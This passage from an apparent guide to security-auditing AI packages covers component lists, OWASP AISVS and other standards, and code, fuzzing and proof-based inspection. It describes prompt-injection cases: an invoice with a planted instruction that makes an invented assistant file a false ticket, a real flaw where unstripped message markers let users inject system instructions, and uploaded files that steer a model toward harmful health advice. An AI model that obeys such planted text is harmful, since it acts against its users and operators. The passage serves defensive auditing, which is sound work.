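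CycloneDX, which added AI support in June 2023, treats a model as a component with its own type. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* shows an invented text-to-speech model whose record includes its ancestor model and a model card (a structured description of purpose, performance and limits). The training dataset is a separate component that the model record points to. In the same style, a shortened record for the invented assistant's main model would be:

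```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "assistant-model",
  "version": "2.4",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7c9…" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "general-model", "version": "1.0" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "fine-tuning-pairs" }] }
  }
}
```

A buyer's program can follow the record from the assistant's model to the general model without anyone having to read a description. CycloneDX's example has no hash for the model, which is unfortunate because suppliers are likely to copy it.

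SPDX works more like a graph, with separate records for the model, its ancestor and each dataset. Labelled relationships connect these records, for example to show that a supplier trained a model on a particular dataset. This makes it easier to describe a dataset that several models share. Rajbahadur and colleagues recount that the working group considered 103 candidate fields for models and datasets and kept 36. It made five mandatory for models and six for datasets, choosing a short list over a complete one so that people would fill it in.

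A formally valid record can contain very little. Both conformance rules for SPDX's AI profile concern licences, so a supplier can satisfy them without providing a hash or naming a dataset. An auditor who asks for "an SPDX file" should also name the fields it must contain.

Both formats are still changing. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) standardises CycloneDX 1.7, while ISO's *SPDX® Specification V3.0* is a draft that ISO's members are commenting on. Meanwhile, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. According to Bennet's *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, this version adds AI agents, prompts and document retrieval to the AI and dataset profile. These additions would cover parts of the invented assistant that have no named place in the G7 elements. The roadmap in Bennet's slides *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) also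 includes a profile for threats and controls that draws on MITRE's ATT&CK, which could eventually put the component list and the attack list in the same file.

### How complete real lists are

The largest measurement so far is Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). They collected the records of 2.9 million models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP tool that reads the model's public page and produces a CycloneDX list. It also scores the list out of 100 based on how many fields the tool could fill.

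The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores make the lists look better than they are, because every model received all 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the file format and a serial number, which the tool supplies itself. The average model earned only about 6 of the 30 points in the model-card category, which includes datasets and limitations.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 lists that had it |
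|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0% |

Almost every list had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. An automatic check that the field isn't empty would have passed nearly all the lists. The field-by-field results don't cover hashes of the weights, so they don't show how often an auditor could match a list to an exact file.

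The tool may have caused some of the blanks. Intended use, for instance, was missing from all 97,940 lists, and it seems unlikely that no publisher had written anything about it. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have influenced which fields appear. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites similar work by D'Avino and colleagues, who traced 99.18% of the missing fields in their own lists to information that was either absent from the model card or in a section their tool didn't read. That figure doesn't separate the facts publishers need to add from those a better tool could find. Lists built by tools from public pages may also differ from those that suppliers prepare for paying customers, which the study didn't examine.

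The results still suggest where an auditor should expect problems. Model pages that cited a research paper named a dataset 65% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Many of the top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed copies of well-known ones such as Llama and Gemma. Anyone who republishes a model can copy its documentation, so a high score doesn't show that the weights are unaltered. The supplier of the invented assistant should compare the hash of its download with a hash from the original maker.

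### What the list leaves open

If the invented supplier replaced its model file with a hosted model, the list would lose its most useful entry, the file's hash. The G7 working group tells authors to mark a hash as unknown when they can't get the file. The list would identify the model only by its name, version label and date, all of which come from the provider. CISA notes that cloud software can change so often that issuing a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both sides, and suggests that providers could supply snapshots automatically. A snapshot would at least show the auditor which version the provider claims to have run on the day of the test. The supplier could also choose a provider that keeps dated versions available and promises in the contract not to alter them.

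Undisclosed training data is harder to work around. The auditor of the invented assistant can check the 12,000 fine-tuning pairs, but the general model probably learned from trillions of words that nobody outside its maker has seen. A hash wouldn't help much, because it only confirms that two people hold the same file. The auditor should mark the entry as unknown and treat poisoning of the general model as a risk that the audit did not rule out.

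*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a component list with cryptographic proofs, criticises the AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX because readers often can't verify the information in them. A signature on the list shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of the data as separate problems and leaves them out of its minimum elements. The auditor should therefore rebuild as much of the list as possible by recalculating the hashes and scanning the installed package for libraries that the supplier left out.

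The G7 working group considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far the system can make decisions by itself, but decided against it because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. It recognised that the element would help people judge the damage from a compromise, especially with AI agents. The omission is understandable in a document that seven governments had to approve, but auditors badly need this information. Two versions of the invented assistant could have the same model hash, lineage and datasets even if one files tickets itself and the other only drafts them for an employee to send. The planted invoice would cause the first version to file a false ticket, while the second would only produce an odd draft.

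SPDX has an optional field for whether a system can act without human involvement, but it accepts little more than a yes or no. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and intends it to record which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval, and what testers have observed it doing. Until tools support this, an auditor can add a line to the list for each action the system can take, stating who has to approve it, as in the last row of the invented list.

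The working group warns that a component list "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. It wants organisations to connect the list to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A scanner could compare the invented assistant's 85 libraries with known vulnerabilities in a few minutes, but it couldn't check whether the main model follows instructions in an invoice.

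## Choosing the requirements to test against

A component list shows an auditor what to examine but doesn't define what counts as a failure, so the auditor and the supplier need to agree on the requirements before testing starts. Without agreed requirements, auditors tend to test what they know best, and readers of the audit report can't distinguish a requirement the package met from one that nobody considered. A supplier could also ask the auditor to drop a test after seeing an unfavourable result.

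With a fixed list, the auditor can mark each requirement as passed, failed, not applicable or not tested. Suppose 130 requirements apply to the example document assistant, and the auditor tests 100, of which the assistant meets 95. The supplier could advertise a 95% pass rate, but a buyer with the full list would see the 30 untested requirements and could ask whether any of them concern the ticket tool.

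Gekker and colleagues argue that an AI security standard must specify which components need protection, which threats they face and what protection is adequate. The scoping work covers most of the components and threats, so the list of requirements mainly has to define adequate protection. Gekker and colleagues also want standards to keep up with changing threats, so a list fixed for one audit may need revision before the next.

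### Four kinds of document

People use "standard" and "framework" for at least four kinds of document. An auditor can see how they differ by applying each one to the same problem. Here, the problem is that the invented assistant's ticket tool writes without anyone's approval.

| Kind of document | Example | Question about the ticket tool |
|---|---|---|
| Management framework | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI RMF | Who in the company decides which actions need approval? |
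| Control catalogue | AI Controls Matrix, NIST SP 800-53 | Has the company set limits on what the assistant may do? |
| Verification standard | OWASP AISVS | Does the software block a high-impact action until a person approves it? |
| Test guide | OWASP AI Testing Guide | Which inputs should a tester try, and which responses reveal a flaw? |

A company might answer the questions about responsibility and limits with a policy document, but somebody has to try the action to find out whether the software blocks it.

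OWASP's Top 10 lists rank the main risks and advise on reducing them, in order to raise awareness. In the 2026 list for language-model applications, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means that a system can do more than its task requires, as the invented ticket tool can. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents to rank the risks. This makes the order more credible, although the data can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

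An auditor with little time can use the ranking in the OWASP Top 10 to decide what to test first. But its entries, such as "prompt injection", are risks rather than conditions that software can meet, so a buyer can't tell what was tested from a supplier's claim to have "passed the OWASP Top 10".

### What AISVS covers

Of the published lists, OWASP's AISVS 1.0 is the closest fit for an audit of a package. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters:

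1. Training data
2. Input validation
3. Model life cycle and change control
4. Infrastructure and deployment
5. Access control and identity
6. Model supply chain
7. Model behaviour and output control
8. Memory, embeddings and vector databases
9. Orchestration and agents
10. Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools
11. Adversarial robustness
12. Monitoring and logging

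For the invented assistant, chapter 6 applies to the general model the supplier downloaded, chapter 8 to the search index, and chapter 9 to the ticket tool. If the assistant doesn't use MCP, the auditor can mark chapter 10 as not applicable.

OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2, which seems right for an assistant that reads contracts and invoices. But suppliers choose their own target level, so one could pick level 1 and truthfully report a pass. Readers therefore need to know the target as well as the result, as with a Common Criteria evaluation.

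**Identifiers.** A citation such as v1.0-C9.4.3 gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. This requirement reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A pre-release draft of the chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, uses the number 9.4.3 for a requirement for audit logs that reveal tampering. An auditor who worked from the draft and cited only "C9.4.3" would appear to have checked credential rotation. OWASP locks each version after release and is working on version 1.01, which may add, remove or change requirements.

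AISVS deliberately omits governance rules, risk assessment methods, product recommendations and ordinary application security. The draft's preface, published by a Japanese translation project as *序文*, tells organisations to use OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) alongside AISVS. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates the current version, 5.0.0, to May 2025.

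An audit of a whole AI package needs both standards. The path traversal flaw in the invented assistant's upload service is an ordinary web weakness, which AISVS omits, so an auditor who used only AISVS could give the package a clean report while any employee could still overwrite files on the server.

Some consultants use AISVS during design, before there is anything to test. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) recommends sending developers the AISVS requirements as a questionnaire, and reports that this leads to fewer redesigns and less repair work. Blueinfy gives no figures and is describing its own consulting work, but the reasoning is sound. The invented supplier could easily have added an approval step to its ticket tool before launch, but now it might have to change how every customer works. The auditor still has to test the questionnaire answers,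 because they are only the developers' claims.

### Evidence for three requirements

The draft preface says that testing, inspection or audit should be able to show objectively whether each requirement is met. Some requirements come much closer to this than others. The rule on credentials is from version 1.0. The other two examples are from the draft of chapter 9, so their wording and numbers may differ in the release.

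**Credentials.** The invented assistant logs in to the ticket system with a secret key, and v1.0-C9.4.3 requires its owner to replace such keys on a schedule. The auditor asks for the schedule and the log of replacements, then tries to log in with an old key. The assistant passes if the schedule says every 90 days, the log shows new keys on 3 January, 3 April and 2 July, and the ticket system rejects the old key. It fails if it still uses the key from installation day. Two auditors would almost certainly agree on the result. However, a schedule of once every ten years would also satisfy the wording, so the report should state the interval as well as the pass.

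**Human approval.** Under draft requirement 9.2.1, the software must block "privileged or irreversible actions" until a person approves them. Once the parties agree that creating a ticket is such an action, the unapproved write described earlier tests this requirement.

The argument is more likely to be about the definition. The draft's examples include financial transfers, changes to user access, destructive deletions and external notifications. The invented supplier could point out that an internal ticket isn't on the list and that anyone can close it. But if the ticket system emails an outside company whenever a ticket opens, opening a ticket also sends an external notification. The auditor should decide which actions count before the test and list them in the report.

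The draft also requires the software to tie each approval to the exact details of the action. To test this, the auditor can get approval for a ticket about a broken printer, change the text to a request for an administrator account, and resubmit it with the same approval. The software should refuse it. One attempt is good evidence because the check is in ordinary code.

Draft requirement 9.7.3, "Verify that post-execution checks detect unintended side effects", is much harder to verify. The auditor can confirm that a check exists by reading the code, but not that it would detect every side effect. Suppose the auditor stages 20 unwanted side effects and the check catches 17. The requirement sets no threshold for passing, and the test doesn't show whether the check would catch kinds of side effects the auditor didn't think of.

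The user's intent may also be unclear. If an employee tells the invented assistant to "deal with this invoice" and it opens a ticket, one auditor might call the ticket a side effect and another might call it the task. The auditor can reduce this disagreement by writing out the 20 cases and a pass mark in advance, and by reporting the 17 catches rather than only a verdict.

At least one requirement in the released version has a similar problem. Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the MCP chapter covers the screening of tool responses for planted instructions. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a filter exists, but has to run many attacks to measure how much it misses.

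OWASP also maintains a research wiki that describes the threat each of the 191 requirements addresses, how to verify the requirement and what evidence to collect. The wiki rates how mature the available tools are. An auditor should read it before agreeing which requirements to test, because a requirement that nobody can test within the budget will end up marked "not tested".

### Test cases for the requirements

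A requirement states what must be true, but the auditor also needs inputs to test it with. OWASP's AI Testing Guide supplies test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers of a system. For the invented assistant, a tester could plant an instruction in an invoice (application), try to recover fine-tuning examples from the assistant's answers (model), check whether the ticket tool can reach systems it doesn't need (infrastructure), and look for personal information in the 12,000 fine-tuning pairs (data).

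Several test cases may apply to one requirement. The auditor could test the approval rule with an instruction planted in an invoice, another planted in a ticket that the assistant reads before editing, and a direct call to the tool. If a planted instruction causes the model to request a ticket but the tool blocks the request, the approval rule passes, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction. The report needs to include the identifiers of both the requirement and the test cases, otherwise a reader may confuse the model's behaviour with a failure of the control.

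The guide covers more than security. Cyber Compliance Watch describes the guide's aim as making AI applications "robust, trustworthy, and compliant", so a security auditor will want to select from its tests rather than run them all. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early work, whereas ASVS is one of its flagship projects. The auditor should record which version of the guide they used.

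### Who has to meet a requirement

AISVS gives little guidance on how a supplier and its customer should divide the work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, addresses this in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with separate auditing guidelines for different roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build AI applications for end users. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers organisations that use those applications. Another set is for companies that run the platforms connecting models, tools and workflows.

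A control has the same wording for every role, but the evidence the auditor looks for differs by role. Control AIS-11, for example, reads "Establish security boundaries for agents."

| Organisation | What the auditor checks for AIS-11 |
|---|---|
| Supplier of the invented assistant | It has defined, documented and approved the agent's role, permitted actions and access to other systems |
| Company that uses the assistant | It trains staff on the risks of agents, approves each agent tool after a documented risk assessment, and monitors use |

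If a planted invoice caused the tool to open a false ticket, the supplier would have to explain why the tool writes without approval, and the customer would have to explain why it switched the tool on. Under the guidelines, the customer's auditor should also confirm that the company doesn't rely only on audits of its providers. This fits the earlier distinction between testing a package as shipped and testing one installation of it.

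The matrix is less suitable for judging a single release, because many of its checks concern a company's processes. For AIS-05, which covers security testing, the supplier's auditor verifies that a testing strategy exists, that tests cover threats such as prompt injection, that someone tracks the results and that the company fixes what it finds. The invented supplier could satisfy these checks with a strategy document, a test log and some closed repair tickets, even if it had run each attack only once.

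Some checks are more technical, such as AIS-09 on input validation, which has the auditor check the supplier's filters against manipulated language, adversarial tokens (odd strings of text that disrupt a model) and attacks in several languages. But the control requires filtering "according to organisational policies", so a company with an undemanding policy has to meet a lower standard. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the matrix to decide who is responsible for each control and AISVS to decide whether the software passes.

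### The NIST overlays

Many US organisations, especially federal agencies, already use NIST's SP 800-53, a large general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST is preparing overlays for AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them, so an agency could extend its existing audits instead of learning a new standard.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST didn't change its earlier documents, so auditors will come across both names.

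The project page for NIST's AI overlays lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no draft of a complete overlay. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 June, but the page still listed neither in October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

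The outline covers only predictive AI, in two settings: forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. Its summary table contains 11 example controls, followed by a longer list of candidates that NIST says is incomplete. The outline applies least privilege to users, services, models and data pipelines, so organisations should give each only the access it needs. Each entry will cite the matching attack in NIST's taxonomy, which would let an auditor trace a control to the threat that justifies it.

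An auditor of the invented assistant would mainly need the overlays on generative AI and agents, which are later in the series. The overlays will also be designed for organisations that already have NIST's standard set of controls for a moderate-impact system. A federal agency probably has these, but a small supplier may not, and then the AI controls would depend on others that nobody had checked. Until the overlays appear, an auditor can use the general SP 800-53 controls for the servers and accounts, and AISVS for the AI-specific parts.

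### Good management and weak packages

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation deals with risk. The NIST framework has four functions: govern (assigning responsibility), map (identifying risks), measure (assessing them) and manage (deciding what to do about them). The company certificates described earlier are based on ISO/IEC 42001.

Both help with decisions that AISVS leaves open. Somebody in the company has to choose between level 2 and level 3, decide how much risk is tolerable and make sure that a named person repairs each finding. Otherwise, a good audit report may have no effect.

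Conformity is still weak evidence of one package's security, because a company can properly manage a risk by choosing to accept it. The invented supplier might record the planted-invoice attack in its risk register, estimate the damage, have a director accept the risk and review the decision every quarter. Its management auditor could be satisfied with this, and the attack would still work. The certificate also doesn't contain the hash of a model file, so it would stay the same if the supplier replaced the weights.

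### The 2025 study of compliance gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure this problem, but its figures need careful reading. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They counted a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Their judgements agreed closely, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Four outside experts then reviewed a subset that favoured the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept only if at least three of them supported it.

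The study found 136 concerns. The researchers rated each one for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. From these ratings Madhavan and colleagues calculated a "compliance-security gap percentage", and reported that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remained "unaddressed". The formula measures something else:

gap percentage = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found) × 100

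This is the share of the problems found that the researchers considered serious. It doesn't measure how many risks a framework fails to address, because the study didn't count the risks the frameworks handle well.

The formula can also give a worse document a better score. A framework with 10 concerns, 8 of them serious, has a gap of 80%. If its publisher adds 30 vague but minor recommendations, the gap falls to 8 out of 40, or 20%, even though all 8 serious concerns remain.

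The published percentages don't match the paper's own counts either:

| Framework | Concerns found | Rated high or extremely high | Published gap | Gap from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |

The frameworks barely differ in the last column, and their ranking almost disappears. This may be because the paper defines "high" in two ways. A concern with "likely" probability and "moderate" severity is rated high under the rule given with the formula, but medium in the risk matrix. In the discussion, Madhavan and colleagues give a third figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one of their tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

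Madhavan and colleagues' root cause score also has a design flaw. The score is each cause's share of a framework's total risk, and they compare the average share across frameworks. The shares add up to 1, so the average depends only on the number of causes. It is 0.25 for the two frameworks with four causes and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. They interpret the higher figure as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated, but any framework with three causes would have the same average.

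The examples of vague wording are more useful than the percentages, and readers can check them. NIST's material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without saying how often. An auditor can't pass or fail a package against phrases like these. Such wording isn't necessarily a fault in documents written to guide organisations. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the three frameworks may serve their original purposes well, but object to companies using them as security standards. The study supports this objection, but it examined texts and not systems, so it can't show that companies following the frameworks suffer more attacks.

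### Matching the list to the audit

Even a good published list will be too general in places, so the auditor can add requirements written for the package, such as the earlier rule that retrieved text must never trigger a write to the ticket system. Each addition needs its own identifier and pass condition, and the report should mark it as local so that nobody looks for it in AISVS.

| Audit | Main list | What to add or watch for |
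|---|---|---|
| A released AI package | AISVS 1.0, usually level 2, with ASVS 5.0.0 | Test cases from the AI Testing Guide, and local requirements for the package's own tools |
| A model file without an application | AISVS chapters on training data, model life cycle, supply chain and robustness | Mark the chapters on agents and tools as not applicable |
| One customer's installation | AI Controls Matrix guidelines for AI customers | AISVS requirements for the accounts, data and tools in use |
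| A design that nobody has built yet | AISVS as a questionnaire | Test the answers after the build |
| A short test with a small budget | A named set of AISVS level 1 requirements | Use the OWASP Top 10 to set priorities, and list what was left out |
| A US federal system | SP 800-53 | AISVS for the AI parts until NIST publishes the overlays |
| A company's management of AI risk | ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI RMF | The result doesn't support a claim about any one package |

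## Inspecting code, dependencies and model files

Once the requirements are agreed, the auditor can inspect the package's code, the libraries it uses and the model files, all of which stay the same between runs. Automatic checks cost less than human review, so it makes sense to run them first and have people look for the flaws that tools miss.

An audit of 25 popular open-source AI projects gives a good idea of what such an inspection finds. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, worked on it in late 2024 and early 2025 for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which support open-source security. The projects, which included training tools, agents and platforms for running language models, had between 1,900 and 172,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The auditors didn't coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They examined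 how each project handled security and then spent four hours reading its code.

| Problem | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No static analysis for security | 19 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| No automatic tool for updating dependencies | 14 |
| No fuzz tests | 23 |
| No security policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw | 16 |
| No consistent review of changes by two maintainers | 25 |
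| No checks of signatures, checksums or origin | 25 |

Because the auditors chose well-known projects, these counts don't give a rate for all AI software. Obscure projects may well be worse.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. Simple ones search for dangerous function calls, while better ones follow data from where an outsider can supply it to where it could do damage, such as a database query or a file write. A tool that follows data should catch the path traversal flaw in the invented document assistant, because a file name passes from the upload form to the disk without a check.

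A model interrupts this tracking. The text of an invoice goes into the model and different text comes out, and a tool that follows variables through code cannot determine how the two are related. The auditor can work around this by configuring the tool to treat all model output as untrusted input. The tool then lists every place where that output could cause an action, including the call to the ticket tool.

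Suppose the tool raises 38 warnings in the assistant's 9,000 lines of Python, and the auditor reads them all and dismisses 33. The remaining five include the upload flaw, the missing approval step, and the line that loads the main model, which accepts a file format that can contain code.

Of the six audited projects that had static analysis for security, only one ran it on all commits. Running it on every commit is probably the easiest improvement for the other five. But static analysis tools mostly recognise known patterns, so a clean result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

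### Known vulnerabilities and automated assessment

A dependency check compares the versions in the component list with databases of published vulnerabilities. Of the 20 projects with vulnerable dependencies, five had 100 or more, three had 50 to 99, seven had 10 to 49, and five had fewer than 10. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. Korczynski and Korczynski still count this as a risk, because attackers also target developers who try out examples.

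A match doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flaw. If six of the invented assistant's 85 libraries have known vulnerabilities, the assistant may call the flawed function in only two of them. The auditor should report all six, since the next release could call the flawed code in the other four, and mark the two where it is already called.

The check also misses unpublished flaws. Thirteen of the 25 projects had received CVEs in the previous two years. The other 12 had none, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on them, so the lack of CVEs may mean that nobody had looked for flaws.

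Language models can automate some of this research. *LibVulnWatch* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that search a library's repository, documentation and vulnerability records. The agents rate the library's licence, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulatory documents from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). Wu and colleagues applied the system to 20 AI libraries at a cost of about 10 cents each, and compared the results with Scorecard, an automatic checklist from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The agents' reports covered 57% to 88% of the applicable Scorecard checks and added between 4 and 19 findings per library. The added findings range from ways to run code remotely to unclear patent terms, and are not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities.

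The ratings are less useful than the reports because they hardly distinguish careful projects from careless ones. All 20 libraries scored 1 for dependencies, and 17 scored 1 for security. This is largely because the scoring rules count missing information as high risk and the agents look for the worst factor in each category. A library without a component list can therefore score as badly as one that ships vulnerable code.

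One condition for the top security rating is that a library has had no CVEs for 24 months. This would rule out a project that invites scrutiny and publishes its flaws, but not the 12 projects that nobody seems to have examined. An auditor can use the agents' reports to decide where to look, but should ignore the totals.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input to the function under test. Fuzzing works best on C and C++ code that reads complicated files, where a memory error can let an attacker take over the program. The obvious target in the invented assistant is the document parser.

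Two of the 25 projects had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously. Korczynski and Korczynski added fuzzing to another project and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing of open-source software. Their harnesses have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

A fuzzer needs a visible failure, such as a crash, to detect a bug, so it would miss a document search that returns another employee's private file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers flaws like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

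An older approach is property-based testing. The tester writes a rule, for example that saving and reopening a document must leave its text unchanged, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out the rules itself. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which many AI packages use.

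Fuzzers are still useful alongside AI bug finders. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two Google tools that search for flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the AI tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. On either figure, each tool finds flaws that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. Google has fuzzed V8 for years, so a fuzzer might do relatively better on an AI project that nobody has fuzzed before.

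### Proofs for 123 libraries

A fuzzer tries only some of the possible inputs, however long it runs. A mathematical proof can cover all of them up to a stated size, but until recently experts needed years to write one for a real program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

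The researchers started from existing fuzz tests. Each test contains the claim that its harness will not fail on any input, and they turned this claim into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified every step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points. They show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The work took a few weeks.

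The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them. An auditor still has to examine what the proofs assume, and *Pre-QED* (2026) lists the main items: the fuzz harness, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, the proof checker, and the computer it runs on.

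The harness deserves the most attention because it defines what "correct" means. Some harnesses include stronger rules, such as that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, while others only call a function and check whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* argues that harnesses written for fuzzing may not suit verification. The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, about two each, and the proof does not cover functions that no harness reaches.

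The proofs also apply to conditions that differ from those on a typical customer's server. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with every library built into one file. Suppose the invented assistant runs on x86 processors, serves several employees at once and loads shared libraries from the disk. A proof for its compression library would still be strong evidence about the source code, but it wouldn't be a proof about the program running on that server. OpenNET lists threading, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks left out.

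An auditor should also check which release the customer has. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and a proof of the repaired code doesn't cover the old release.

Later work has started to fill some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the protocol code of the messaging app Signal, as compiled for Arm processors. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers have to trust, almost three times the length of the invented assistant's own code.

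Most of the standard Python interpreter has not yet been proved correct. Andrews and Zhang (2026) report in *Formalizing CPython* that AI agents have formalised and checked 16% of it. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

Bugs in code that a proof doesn't cover can also make a verified program unsafe. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. For an AI package, the largest omission from such a proof is the model. A proof that the invented assistant's libraries never crash doesn't show whether the assistant will follow instructions contained in an invoice.

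### What four hours of reading can support

In manual review, a person reads the code with an attacker's aims in mind. Korczynski and Korczynski focused on critical traditional flaws and on OWASP's 2024 list of risks for language-model applications. They found 10 AI-specific vulnerabilities in 100 hours across the 25 projects.

Several of these findings were prompt injections caused by ordinary programming errors. One application joined user and system messages into a single string, with markers to show where each began and ended, but didn't remove those markers from what users typed. An attacker could therefore end their own message early and add text that the model would receive as a system instruction. A developer can fix this in the line that joins the messages. Two other findings concerned programs that downloaded data for training or for the model to read, without checking that it was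 the expected data.

A four-hour review can establish that a flaw exists, because one working demonstration is enough, but not that a project is free of flaws. A reviewer reading all 9,000 lines of the invented assistant in four hours would have to cover more than 37 lines a minute, with no time to test anything. Comparing projects by number of findings would also be unfair, since a clean result may only mean that the project was large. Korczynski and Korczynski describe the four hours as a demonstration of what minimal effort can find, which seems the right way to read the results.

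The same review would be more productive now. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues announced a general-purpose model that they call "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", along with a project to use it on critical software (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). A reviewer can have agents read all the code, then spend the four hours confirming their reports. Attackers have access to capable models too, so a clean report from early 2025 gives less assurance today than when the auditors wrote it.

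The audit's most instructive case is an application that lets people upload documents and images and ask a language model about them. Its users might be analysts working with files from strangers. The auditors showed that anyone who controlled one of the files could make the model give harmful health recommendations, or leave out or contradict other files. Better tools don't help much here, because the auditors could not point to a line of code that caused the problem. They found it by considering who supplies the files and what the answers are for.

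A code reviewer could read every line of that application and find that each works as its programmer intended. Korczynski and Korczynski added that no mechanism available at the time could reliably separate harmful files from harmless ones.

Code review still helps to limit the damage. In the invented assistant, it can show that a planted invoice could trigger a ticket but couldn't reach the payroll database, because no code connects the two. Behavioural testing is needed to measure how often the model would follow the instructions in the invoice.

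### Model files that run code

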